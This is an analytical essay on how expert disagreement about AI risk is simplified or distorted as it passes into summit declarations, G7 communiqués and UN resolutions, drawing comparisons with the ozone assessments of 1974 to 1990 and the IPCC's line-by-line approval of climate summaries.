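# How expert disagreement about AI risk enters intergovernmental texts, and what changes on the way

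## How an expert's claim becomes a government text

Since 2023, governments have jointly addressed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in declarations at international AI summits, communiqués of the G7 group of rich democracies, and resolutions of the United Nations (UN). The diplomats who wrote these texts drew on researchers and the heads of AI companies for an account of the dangers. These experts disagree about what could go wrong and how likely it is.

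Two sentences from 2023 suggest how a claim can change on its way into a government text. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, as pandemics and nuclear war are. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Five months later 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they stated that the most advanced AI models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". This sentence mentions neither extinction nor nuclear war, though "catastrophic"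 is broad enough to cover human extinction as well as a very bad cyberattack. It also leaves out the people who made the original claim, since the governments speak for themselves.

An expert's claim passes through several groups of people before it appears in an adopted government text, a process called transmission. Experts publish, sign letters and meet ministers. Advisers choose which of their claims to pass on, officials in the host country write a draft, and officials elsewhere ask for changes until their leaders can accept it. Any of these people can change the claim, often for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

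### Who controls the wording

At a summit, the host government writes the first draft of the declaration. Before the Bletchley summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on a British draft dated 16 October that had been circulated to attendees. Officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit. According to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States to negotiate it. Writing the first draft gives the host an advantage, because other governments respond to the text they are given, and it is easier to negotiate its wording than to change its subject. The phrase "even catastrophic" in the British draft stayed in the declaration, but "most dangerous capabilities" became "most significant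 capabilities".

A host that wants fewer arguments can issue a chair's summary, its own account of what people said, which the other participants need not approve. Britain did this for the first day's discussions at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) carries a notice that Britain published it "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document". Such a summary can include a warning that no declaration would contain, but readers cannot tell how many participants agreed with the warning, and no government, including the host, has to support it.

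The G7 has issued both negotiated texts and chair's summaries. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, do most of the negotiating, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, describes texts that officials negotiated until hours before publication, but also five summits in a row, from 2002 to 2006, at which the host leader issued a statement summarising the discussion. Emmanuel Macron tried to return to that practice in 2019. BuzzFeed News' *Trump Keeps On Disrupting G7 Summits* cites a diplomatic note in which a French official said that Macron preferred a chair's summary to endless haggling. The summit still produced a declaration, which Macron drafted himself with the other leaders in little more than an hour during the closing session, according to Agence Europe's *A final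 declaration developed in an innovative way*. It is more typical for officials to negotiate the wording, as they did for the G7 foreign ministers' meeting of 2025. Deccan Herald's *G7 diplomats reach deal on joint statement for ministers to approve* reports that they changed a promise of security "guarantees" for a truce in Ukraine to "assurances".

In the UN General Assembly, a member state, called the sponsor, usually writes the draft resolution. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide for students who simulate UN debates, says that sponsors and co-sponsors discuss the text with others, but only they change it until the Assembly takes it up. The resulting resolution has little legal force because the Assembly can only recommend, according to the handbook of the world federation of UN associations (WFUNA, 2025).

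A sentence's position in a resolution also affects how precise it has to be. The opening paragraphs, called the preamble, give the reasons for acting, and the numbered operative paragraphs set out what governments have decided. The United Nations' *Drafting Resolutions*, a companion guide, asks for precision in the operative part but calls some imprecision in the preamble "tolerable". A claim about how dangerous AI is belongs with the reasons, so it goes in the preamble, where the drafting standard is lower.

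In an expert assessment, by contrast, appointed experts review existing research for governments and write the text themselves, so they can report a disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of general-purpose AI, has a passage on loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It reports that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the chance is modest but the harm so severe that it deserves attention. No government would need to object to that passage, because it doesn't commit any of them to a view. Governments do have a say in some assessments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help set the questions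 for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. They approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The experts remain responsible for judging the evidence.

### Consensus and agreed language

The G7 never votes, and the General Assembly has adopted most of its resolutions since 1975 without a vote. Both work by consensus, which means a text passes only if no participating government formally objects. As the United Nations guide explains, a delegation can use this power to extract concessions, and the text's supporters often grant them because they would rather have a weaker text than none.

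This power is limited because holdouts come under more pressure as other governments settle. Where a vote is possible, a government that pushes too far may also lose the vote and any concessions it had already won. Governments in the G7 don't face that threat.

Consensus is also weaker than agreement. A government may let a text through because it has no strong view, or despite considerable objections because nearly everyone else wants it. So when governments adopt a sentence about AI by consensus, it follows only that none of them thought it worth blocking, not that any of them believes it.

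Negotiators have several techniques for getting to that point. Susan Biniaz (2016), in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities*, collected examples from her years as an American climate negotiator. One is deliberately imprecise wording, which avoids a dispute so that each side can keep its position. Others are compromises between two positions, or cosmetic changes that help a government accept the text. Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown* gives another example, the verb "consider", which lets a conference postpone a decision while appearing to make one. Similarly, in a text about AI, a government that expects a catastrophe and one that thinks the idea far-fetched can both sign a sentence about "potential" harm.

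Long UN texts go through several readings. In the first, the chair takes the committee through the draft passage by passage and puts disputed words in square brackets. Later readings deal only with the bracketed words. According to the United Nations guide, there is a strong convention against reopening anything that delegates have provisionally agreed. The procedure has no step at which a scientist checks whether an amended sentence still matches the research behind it.

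Once governments have adopted wording by consensus, it becomes "agreed language", which they can reuse without fighting over it again. This definition comes from *The Importance of Consensus at the UN* by C-Fam, an advocacy group that follows UN negotiations. Training slides from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, advise whoever runs a negotiation to build the first draft from paragraphs of agreed language. *The Future in the Past* (Biazatti, 2023) observes that treaty drafters, too, often copy old wording instead of writing new.

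Reusing agreed wording saves time when a subject changes slowly. AI changes quickly, so a phrase that governments agreed on in 2023 can reappear in 2026, after both the technology and expert opinion have changed. Its reappearance is poor evidence that experts still hold the view, and no evidence that more of them do.

### Simplification and distortion

Every short text has to leave things out. If a minister reads the *International AI Safety Report*'s passage on loss of control and tells parliament that experts disagree widely about the risk, the minister has simplified the passage but described it accurately. Telling parliament that experts expect AI to escape human control, or that they dismiss the idea, would be distortion. Distortion is a change, intended or not, that would mislead a reader about what experts believe, how strongly they believe it or how many of them do.

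Five kinds of change can distort an expert's claim. The table shows each one applied to an invented passage: "Some researchers believe that AI systems could escape human control; others find this implausible. Criminals already use AI for fraud."

| Change | What the drafter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves a claim out | "Criminals already use AI for fraud." |
| Added hedge | Weakens a claim with "may", "could" or "potential" | "AI may create a potential for fraud." |
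| Lost attribution | Removes the people who hold the view | "AI systems could escape human control." |
| Merging | Puts separate risks into one list | "AI poses risks such as fraud and loss of control." |
| Hardening | Presents a contested claim as settled | "AI systems will escape human control unless governments act." |

The hedge in the table applies to the fraud, which is already happening, and so makes a documented harm sound speculative. Merging is easy to overlook because every item on the list remains true, but readers can no longer tell that experts agree about one item and are divided over the other. Governments did something similar in the Bletchley Declaration, where a single sentence covers both deliberate misuse of AI and "unintended issues of control".

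A claim can also change before any diplomat is involved. The one-sentence statement signed in May 2023 compares priorities, saying that governments should work on the risk of extinction from AI as they do on pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's own press release hardened that claim the same day. Its headline includes "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the risks themselves, and nobody had signed that comparison.

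None of the five changes is always a distortion. A hedge can correct an expert who was too confident, and leaving out a claim that hardly anyone holds may give readers a better picture of the field. Judging a change requires knowing from another source what experts thought at the time.

### Ten invented experts

Governments have relied on wording like "potential for catastrophic harm". To examine such wording, suppose ten hypothetical experts estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is about 12%. Suppose also that all ten experts in a second group say 1%, and all ten in a third say 40%.

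"There is potential for catastrophic harm" is true of all three groups, because it is true whenever the probability is above zero. Yet the third group thinks a catastrophe forty times as likely as the second does, and the first group cannot agree on whether it is remote or an even bet. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the loss exact. Take a reader who knows that one of the three groups advised the government and gives each a probability of 1/3. If diplomats would have written the same sentence in each case, the probability of the sentence given any of the groups is 1, and the reader's new probability for, say, the third group is

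(1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/3) = 1/3.

A reader can't learn from the sentence how likely the experts think a catastrophe is, or whether they disagree. A sentence with that information would be hardly longer, for example, "Seven of ten experts put the chance at 10% or less, and three at 20% or more."

Something similar happened in American intelligence after an official estimate in March 1951 called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had read it as far lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their odds ran from 20–80 to 80–20. They were a few colleagues in one office, with no national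 interests to defend, and they had still agreed on a phrase without noticing that they disagreed about how likely an attack was. A survey described in David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other such expressions.

Still, Kent saw a use for the bare word "possible". When an event matters greatly and nobody can honestly give odds, the word can at least prompt a government to make plans. Some AI risks may well be like that. But Kent wanted writers to use the word sparingly, because readers who see it on every page stop noticing it. His argument also justifies leaving out only the odds, since diplomats who cannot say how likely a catastrophe is can still say that experts disagree about it.

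### Two expectations

Judging only by these procedures, one might expect consensus to weaken warnings. The most reluctant government can block the text, so strong claims should be softened or dropped before the final version. The British Foreign Policy Group's *Practicalities and principles of consensus* argues that full consensus in the G7 can mean omitting central issues altogether, and cites the lack of a communiqué in 2025. A review of six environmental regimes, *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018), offers some support. It concludes that governments follow scientific advice less when political conflict and scientific uncertainty are high. Early in the acid rain negotiations, for instance, Britain called the evidence inconclusive and argued that it need not act. Conflict and uncertainty are also high for AI. But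 the review's finding concerns whether governments act on advice, and they can describe a danger strongly without acting on it.

Access to leaders gives a reason to expect the opposite. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts the people who argue about AI into three camps: those who warn of existential risk (human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future), accelerationists who see regulation as the threat, and critical scholars who care most about present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. If one camp has the attention of the host country's leaders, its view could reach the first draft without the other two camps' objections. The Bletchley summit makes this plausible. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) relates that in May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, discussed how severe existential risk was, and argued that Britain could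 lead an international summit on AI. Sunak announced one in June. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes how precisely Britain confined the summit's scope to the safety of the most advanced models. Still, this sequence does not prove that the meeting led to Sunak's decision, and the governments at Bletchley also included bias, privacy and fairness in their declaration.

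If consensus waters warnings down, the final text should be weaker than the draft, with more hedges and omissions. If the content depends on which experts have access, the draft should already present one camp's claims without attribution, perhaps with more certainty than the camp expressed, and omit its critics' claims. Both could be true of the same text, with access determining the subject and consensus then weakening the wording. The comparison is difficult because drafts seldom become public.

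*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper by researchers who are themselves worried about an "irreversible loss of human control", acknowledges a "lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. When experts are this divided, a weaker sentence may represent them better than the strong one it replaced. If negotiators softened a warning, it therefore matters whose warning it was and how many other experts would have signed it.

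## The ozone assessments, 1974 to 1990

In the 1970s scientists disagreed about whether a gas in spray cans threatened the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the gas, while much of the science was still in dispute.

### A hypothesis and its critics

Companies used synthetic chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and aerosols because they are stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that this stability made them dangerous. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator on ozone, explains in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most gases break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs rise slowly into the stratosphere and stay there for decades, until radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A year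 earlier, two other researchers had theorised that free chlorine would start a chain reaction that destroyed ozone. Molina and Rowland forecast an ozone loss of 7% to 13% over a hundred years, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992).

Rowlands, in *International Regime Formation*, notes that the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone rested on theory and limited laboratory work, and that it concerned a region of the atmosphere so little studied that some called it the "ignorosphere". DuPont, the largest CFC producer, objected in 1979 that nobody had detected any ozone loss and that every forecast came from computer models built on uncertain assumptions. Both objections were accurate, though DuPont had an obvious interest in raising them.

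The American government asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises it, to estimate how much ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions continued.

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2% to 20%, most likely 6% to 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The 1979 estimate of ozone loss was more than double the most likely value given in 1976, and the 1984 estimate was at most a quarter of the 1979 one. Much of the change came from new chemistry. In an October 1981 paper held in the records of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the Chemical Manufacturers Association pointed out that revisions had cut the calculated loss from about 10% to about 6% in a year. The models were also sensitive to assumptions about market growth. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, cites projections in which the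 harm to health was 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

Yet every later estimate lies within the range of 2% to 20% that the Academy gave in 1976. Anyone who remembered only the most likely value would have thought that scientists kept changing their minds, and governments mostly noticed those changes. Rowlands describes policymakers in the early 1980s waiting for a clear answer, and the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calling the theory "highly controversial".

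Even similar figures led to different advice. A British government report of 1976 projected a possible ozone loss of 8% in a hundred years and did not treat it as significant. The Academy's most likely figure that year was slightly lower, but it thought some regulation would almost certainly become necessary. It did not recommend an immediate ban, and newspapers interpreted its position differently. The New York Times reported that scientists backed new aerosol curbs, while the Washington Post reported that a "science unit" opposed an aerosol ban.

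The choice of comparison also mattered. The chairman of Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution said that ten more years of CFC production would, at worst, increase people's exposure to harmful ultraviolet light by as much as moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England. The Academy's 1982 report instead predicted 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for each 1% of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At that rate, even the low 1984 estimate of ozone loss implied 24,000 to 120,000 more cases.

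The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978. A law passed the year before had made this easier by letting the EPA act without proof. The agency could regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research but set no limits on CFCs. Only an accompanying resolution linked CFCs to changes in the ozone layer, and Rowlands reports that delegates would accept no more than a "possibility" of such a link. Despite this cautious wording about the science, the governments also urged one another to control emissions "to the maximum extent practicable", as Grundmann (2018) notes in *Ozone and climate governance*.

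Two months later the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. Ozone there in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. The team had hesitated to publish because the result seemed unbelievable. American satellites had recorded the same collapse, but programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far outside the expected range. None of the models had predicted the collapse. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level with no visible effect, and that ozone collapsed once the concentration passed about two parts per billion.

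By then a large international assessment was under way. NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had started it in 1984 with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP, the German research ministry and the European Commission. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year, and the result, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, ran to nearly 1,100 pages.

A government can dismiss a foreign academy's report more easily than one that its own scientists helped to write, and the assessment's international authorship addressed this old problem. At a meeting in Munich in 1978, British and French officials had cited "new developments" that nobody had published and that technical experts had given little credence a week earlier. One account of the meeting, which Rowlands quotes, suggests that the officials would have felt less free to do this if European scientists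 had been more involved in the research.

American industry changed its position in September 1986, when a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls. Formal talks began that December. The European Community was the main opponent, and Benedick says his delegation found an official Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Some officials in Washington also tried to weaken the American position, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Benedick told his own delegation never to exaggerate the science, because opponents could use any exaggeration against them. In April 1987 atmospheric modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, and largely agreed that continued emissions could cause significant ozone losses. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September, and it took effect in January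 1989, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024).

### What governments did not know when they signed

Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Nobody had found an increase in harmful ultraviolet light at the ground, and the few available measurements showed a decrease.

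The cause of the Antarctic hole was also unknown. In 1986 scientists had three theories: chlorine from CFCs, natural movements of air, and the solar cycle. An American expedition that year ruled out the solar cycle but not the other two. While delegates negotiated in Montreal, a larger expedition was flying instruments through the hole. It found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, was high. The first results came out about two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed.

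In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists from ten countries, reported that ozone had fallen by small but significant amounts over populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", but Grundmann says it agreed on the decline and not on its causes. The evidence was probably stronger for Antarctica than for the rest of the world, and a headline in the journal *Nature* that month attributed only "part of" the global decline to CFCs.

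Government wording soon followed, and in May 1989 ministers in Helsinki declared that there was "wide agreement among scientists" that ozone depletion "will threaten" present and future generations without stricter controls. Governments had gone from "possibility" to "will" in four years, but the evidence had also changed, and the declaration attributed the judgement to scientists. In June 1990 governments agreed in London to a faster timetable.

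### The assessment panels

The Protocol requires governments to review its controls in light of new evidence, and expert panels supply that evidence. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* lists three, covering the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. Scientists write and review the scientific report. According to WMO/UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998), hundreds take part in each edition, and hundreds more wrote the studies it cites. The first edition under the Protocol appeared in 1989, and the next four followed in 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002.

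Governments do not approve the ozone panels' scientific summary line by line, as they do the climate panel's. A delegation that dislikes a finding can therefore argue against a proposed control, but it cannot ask the scientists to soften the wording. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) write that the panels' advice reaches governments "unedited and uncensored", in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*. That issue was written largely by people who had worked on the problem.

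According to NOAA's copy of the 1989 assessment, a chapter comparing the effects of different chemicals drew extensively on a study that involved more than 50 scientists and was sponsored by fifteen CFC producers. The companies knew the chemicals well, but they also hoped to sell the replacements.

### Why the science carried

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, credits authoritative assessment with narrowing the dispute, which left opponents less uncertainty to exploit. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* came out in 1986, the year American industry accepted controls and talks began, so the timing fits his account. But in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, Parson (2003) also finds that scientists did not resolve the two alarming claims of 1985, extreme loss over Antarctica and large loss worldwide, until the year after the Protocol, so assessment cannot have settled them for the delegates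 in Montreal. Assessment better explains the stricter controls of 1990, which followed the Trends Panel.

Haas mainly credits what he calls an epistemic community, a network of experts and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted CFCs regulated. Its members persuaded the American government and DuPont, which changed the choices facing everyone else. The network could therefore have mattered before the scientific case was complete. This explanation fits the timing poorly, because Rowland had campaigned since the 1970s and American policy still stalled in the early 1980s. Haas's definition also makes his claim easier to satisfy. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Benedick, the chief negotiator, as a member, and a community that includes him is bound to have influenced the negotiations.

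Decision-making rules limited the network's influence in Europe. Haas notes that the European Community first worked out its position in a small committee of past, present and future chairs. The committee could support stricter controls when Britain was not a member, but the full group worked by consensus, so Britain could still block them.

Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, emphasises "knowledge brokers", who turned uncertain research into terms that governments could use. According to India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), she considers the network theory only a partial explanation, because influence depended on who framed and interpreted the science. The timing supports her argument, since the cause of the ozone hole was still unknown in 1987, when the hole could alarm people without proving anything about CFCs. Grundmann observes that the word "hole"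 replaced an image of fabric slowly wearing thin and made the problem seem urgent.

The EPA reframed the problem in more technical terms at Helsinki in 1989, when it showed governments how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain under different controls. Chlorine levels follow fairly directly from emissions, whereas forecasts of ozone loss relied on models that had not predicted the ozone hole. Governments that had once resisted anything beyond a freeze on two CFCs now called for an early end to many chemicals. But the Trends Panel had already reported by then, so it is hard to tell how much the reframing added to the effect of the new evidence. Litfin's theory also has to explain why some framings lost, such as the comparison with southern England, which was also easy to grasp.

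Grundmann doubts that scientists' united position explains the treaty at all, and points to commercial interests. After the 1978 aerosol ban, American producers complained that their European rivals had an unfair advantage, and they wanted the same rules for everyone. This could explain why they accepted controls in 1986, two years before the Trends Panel reported. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for the producers. The evidence that they foresaw this outcome is weaker. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of DuPont's CFC business on a "billion-pound market" for alternatives, but he said this in 1988, after governments had created that market by signing the treaty.

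Judging by the dates, the American network and American commercial interests best explain why governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the assessments best explain why they kept tightening it afterwards. This fits Andresen and colleagues' conclusion that scientific knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for an effective agreement.

### What AI shares with ozone

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, name the ozone science panel as one precedent for an international commission on AI. They warn that such a commission would have little research to work with and would have to resist politicisation. The ozone scientists faced both difficulties, but they were arguing about something they could measure. They could use aircraft, balloons and satellites to check whether ozone levels had fallen and whether chlorine was present where they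 had. Researchers can test what an AI system can do, but they have no comparable way to measure the chance that people will lose control of one. Experts who disagree about that chance could still disagree after seeing the same test results.

CFCs and AI are more alike in how few companies produce them. Five companies in four countries dominated the world's CFC output, and a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI models. An agreement is easier to negotiate and check when there are few producers. Controls on AI may be harder to maintain, though, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it for download, while every tonne of CFCs had to come from a factory. DuPont spent years publicly arguing that the danger from CFCs was unproven, whereas the heads of leading AI companies signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from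 AI.

The largest difference between ozone and AI is the availability of substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution more than most environmental problems did. Roll-on deodorants and pump sprays were already on sale in the 1970s. The Protocol's targets were at first beyond the best available technology, according to Benedick, but companies met them sooner and more cheaply than expected. Narrower AI systems could replace general-purpose ones for some tasks, but no company sells a model that matches the most capable ones and is known to be free of their risks.

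## How governments approve climate science, 1988 to 2026

Governments kept a say in the wording of climate science, which they had not done with ozone science. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess existing research. Its member governments, now 195, approve the summary of each major report line by line, in a meeting with the scientists who drafted it.

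The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years. Three working groups assess the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation). Each group writes a report, often more than 1,000 pages long, and a summary for policymakers of around 30 pages. A synthesis report then brings the findings together. Few non-specialists read the long reports. Ministers, journalists and climate negotiators use the summaries, so governments fight hardest over those.

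### From outline to draft

Governments first approve a report's outline, which lets them influence what scientists assess before the writing starts. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how the larger emitters used this stage of the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, to resist chapter headings that would have raised the question of how to group countries.

Governments also nominate the authors, but the IPCC's bureau, a committee they elect, chooses among the nominees. For the sixth assessment, it picked 721 experts from 2,858 nominations (Crippa and Bayer, 2026, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*), so a government cannot count on placing any particular person. Countries with many researchers still supply most of the authors. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the drafters of the summaries for the fifth and sixth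 assessments.

Two authors from each chapter usually help write the summary, and governments then send written comments on the draft. They sent 4,954 comments on the 2022 mitigation summary, more than 100 per page. The authors decide what to do with each comment. In a sample of 3,646 comments, Crippa and Bayer found that authors worked 31% into the text and deleted something in response to 8%. Those are generous estimates of governments' influence, because the researchers counted any change that addressed a comment, however slight.

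IPCC authors accepted comments more often from the country where they worked. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives, since governments hand out research money and appointments. But when they asked IPCC authors to judge invented comments with randomly assigned nationalities, they found no such favouritism. The experiment was probably too small to detect it, and participants didn't have the full report, which authors normally check comments against.

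### The approval session

The first attempts at approval were chaotic. In 1990 the session on an overall synthesis ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at one another on the podium. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted caveats and a mention of possible benefits to farming. By 1993 the IPCC's rules required governments to approve the summaries line by line, after a review in which they could comment on the draft.

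A session normally lasts about five days. The chair puts one passage at a time on a large screen, and delegates ask for changes. The people who drafted the passage sit on the podium and judge whether each proposal fits the underlying chapter and the research it cites. If a dispute drags on, the chair sends the drafters and the delegations concerned to a side meeting, and they bring new wording back to the full session.

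Authors can therefore refuse an amendment because it contradicts the underlying report. Scientists have no such power over a UN resolution or a summit declaration. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia wanted to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. The IPCC defined "very likely" as a probability above 90%. One proposal was to drop the "very", but the published summary kept it. At that year's session on impacts, a lead author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the stated certainty of another finding, though accounts of the incident differ.

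The underlying report protects a summary against false additions much better than against omissions. An author can show that a new sentence has no support in the chapters, but a summary that omits a finding or states it more vaguely is still consistent with the report. Authors can argue for a passage, and some have threatened to resign or to publish what governments deleted, but they cannot make governments approve it. The deadline also makes deletion more likely, because cutting the disputed text is the quickest way to end a dispute on the last night.

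The IPCC's early rules required governments to try their best to reach consensus and stated that, where this failed, "differing views shall be explained, and, upon request, recorded". A summary could therefore have kept a disputed passage and named the governments that rejected it.

The threat of being named has helped to produce consensus. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation missed a side meeting and then objected to the text that came out of it. The lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, and the head of the delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, told Santer that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote. Readers of that footnote would have learned that an oil exporter disagreed, but not whether scientists did.

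Of the 100 or so governments that attend, Hughes identifies only about 30 that regularly take part in these arguments. In the sixth assessment, India, Saudi Arabia, the United States, and the EU and its members made 59% of the recorded interventions. Most countries send only one delegate to the sessions on the synthesis reports, so they cannot follow two side meetings at once.

In *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, De Pryck (2021) studied the summary of the 2014 synthesis report and concluded that, through layers of compromise, governments and authors had reached consensus on the document as a whole rather than on its individual statements. A delegation may accept a sentence it dislikes because another sentence it wanted has stayed in.

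### How much the text changes

Most stories about approval sessions describe fights and give a poor idea of what usually happens. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts and final versions of all eight summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by between 17% and 53%.

Mach and colleagues also traced 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts. Authors made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. They assigned each revision up to two purposes. Authors worked mainly on clarity, scientific rigour and explanation before the session, while policy relevance and fuller lists of examples became more important during it. Changing how heavily a statement was qualified accounted for only about 6% of the purposes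 assigned to revisions made in the session.

This is evidence against the idea that governments spend the session adding hedges. However, the count treats all revisions alike, and dropping one "very" could matter more than adding ten examples. Mach and colleagues also chose the summary they knew best, which helped them understand the revisions but made them less detached judges of why people had asked for them.

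A more recent study measured how far the wording had moved. Bayer and Crippa (2024), in *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations*, compared three versions of the 2022 mitigation summary: the draft of November 2021, the interim version that authors produced after the written comments, and the final version that governments approved in April 2022. For each paragraph they found D, the smallest number of single-character edits that would turn one version into another, and calculated

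similarity = 1 − D / (number of characters in the longer version).

Paragraphs score 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common. Compared with the draft, the interim version scored 0.51 on average and the final version 0.39. Much of the rewriting therefore happened before the session began, as with the 2014 summary on impacts.

These low scores do not measure distortion. Turning "Emissions will fall" into "Emissions will not fall" takes four edits (three letters and a space) in a sentence of 23 characters, so the two score 0.83 although they have opposite meanings. "Coal use must fall by 2030" and "By 2030, coal use must fall" mean the same but score only about 0.3. Added text also lowers the score, even if every original word is kept. The 2022 summary grew from 17,359 words to 22,212 after the written comments. Spread evenly, that growth alone would have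 lowered the similarity to about 0.78, so authors must also have reworded or rearranged a good deal. A second measure, which compares vocabulary and ignores word order, gave 0.75 for the same stage, so authors had evidently kept much of the vocabulary.

One headline statement in the draft was that energy efficiency had failed to make up for growing carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry. According to Bayer and Crippa, the report's authors toned down the extent of this failure after the written comments, and the statement was softened further in the approval session. Whether these edits distorted the finding depends on which version better matched the underlying chapter, which can't be determined from a similarity score.

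Some critics think the summaries instead exaggerate the science. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes a preprint by Galiani and colleagues that finds the summaries more extreme than the underlying reports. Pielke calls the result preliminary because the data were not yet available. Even if it is correct, governments may not be responsible, since scientists write the draft summary and choose which findings go into it.

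### Who asks for changes

Bayer and Crippa's first version also found that governments whose economies earned more from oil were more likely to comment on the substance of a paragraph. In January 2026 they still listed their longer version, *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (2025), as a working paper. It divides the summary into 40 parts and relates the number of comments on each to a country's oil wealth per person. The model predicts about three comments per part from Spain, which has almost no oil, nine from Norway and thirteen from Saudi Arabia.

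The Saudi prediction looks too high. Crippa and Bayer's later dataset, which excludes some kinds of comment, contains 202 comments from Saudi Arabia, or about five per part. The general pattern is more believable than the prediction, but it is a correlation, and a government that comments a lot does not necessarily want weaker science. Small island states that rising seas could destroy also commented heavily, and countries that eat a lot of beef were more likely to comment on the passages about farming and land use. Bayer and Crippa stress that some governments are trying to obstruct, while others want a global report to reflect conditions in their own country.

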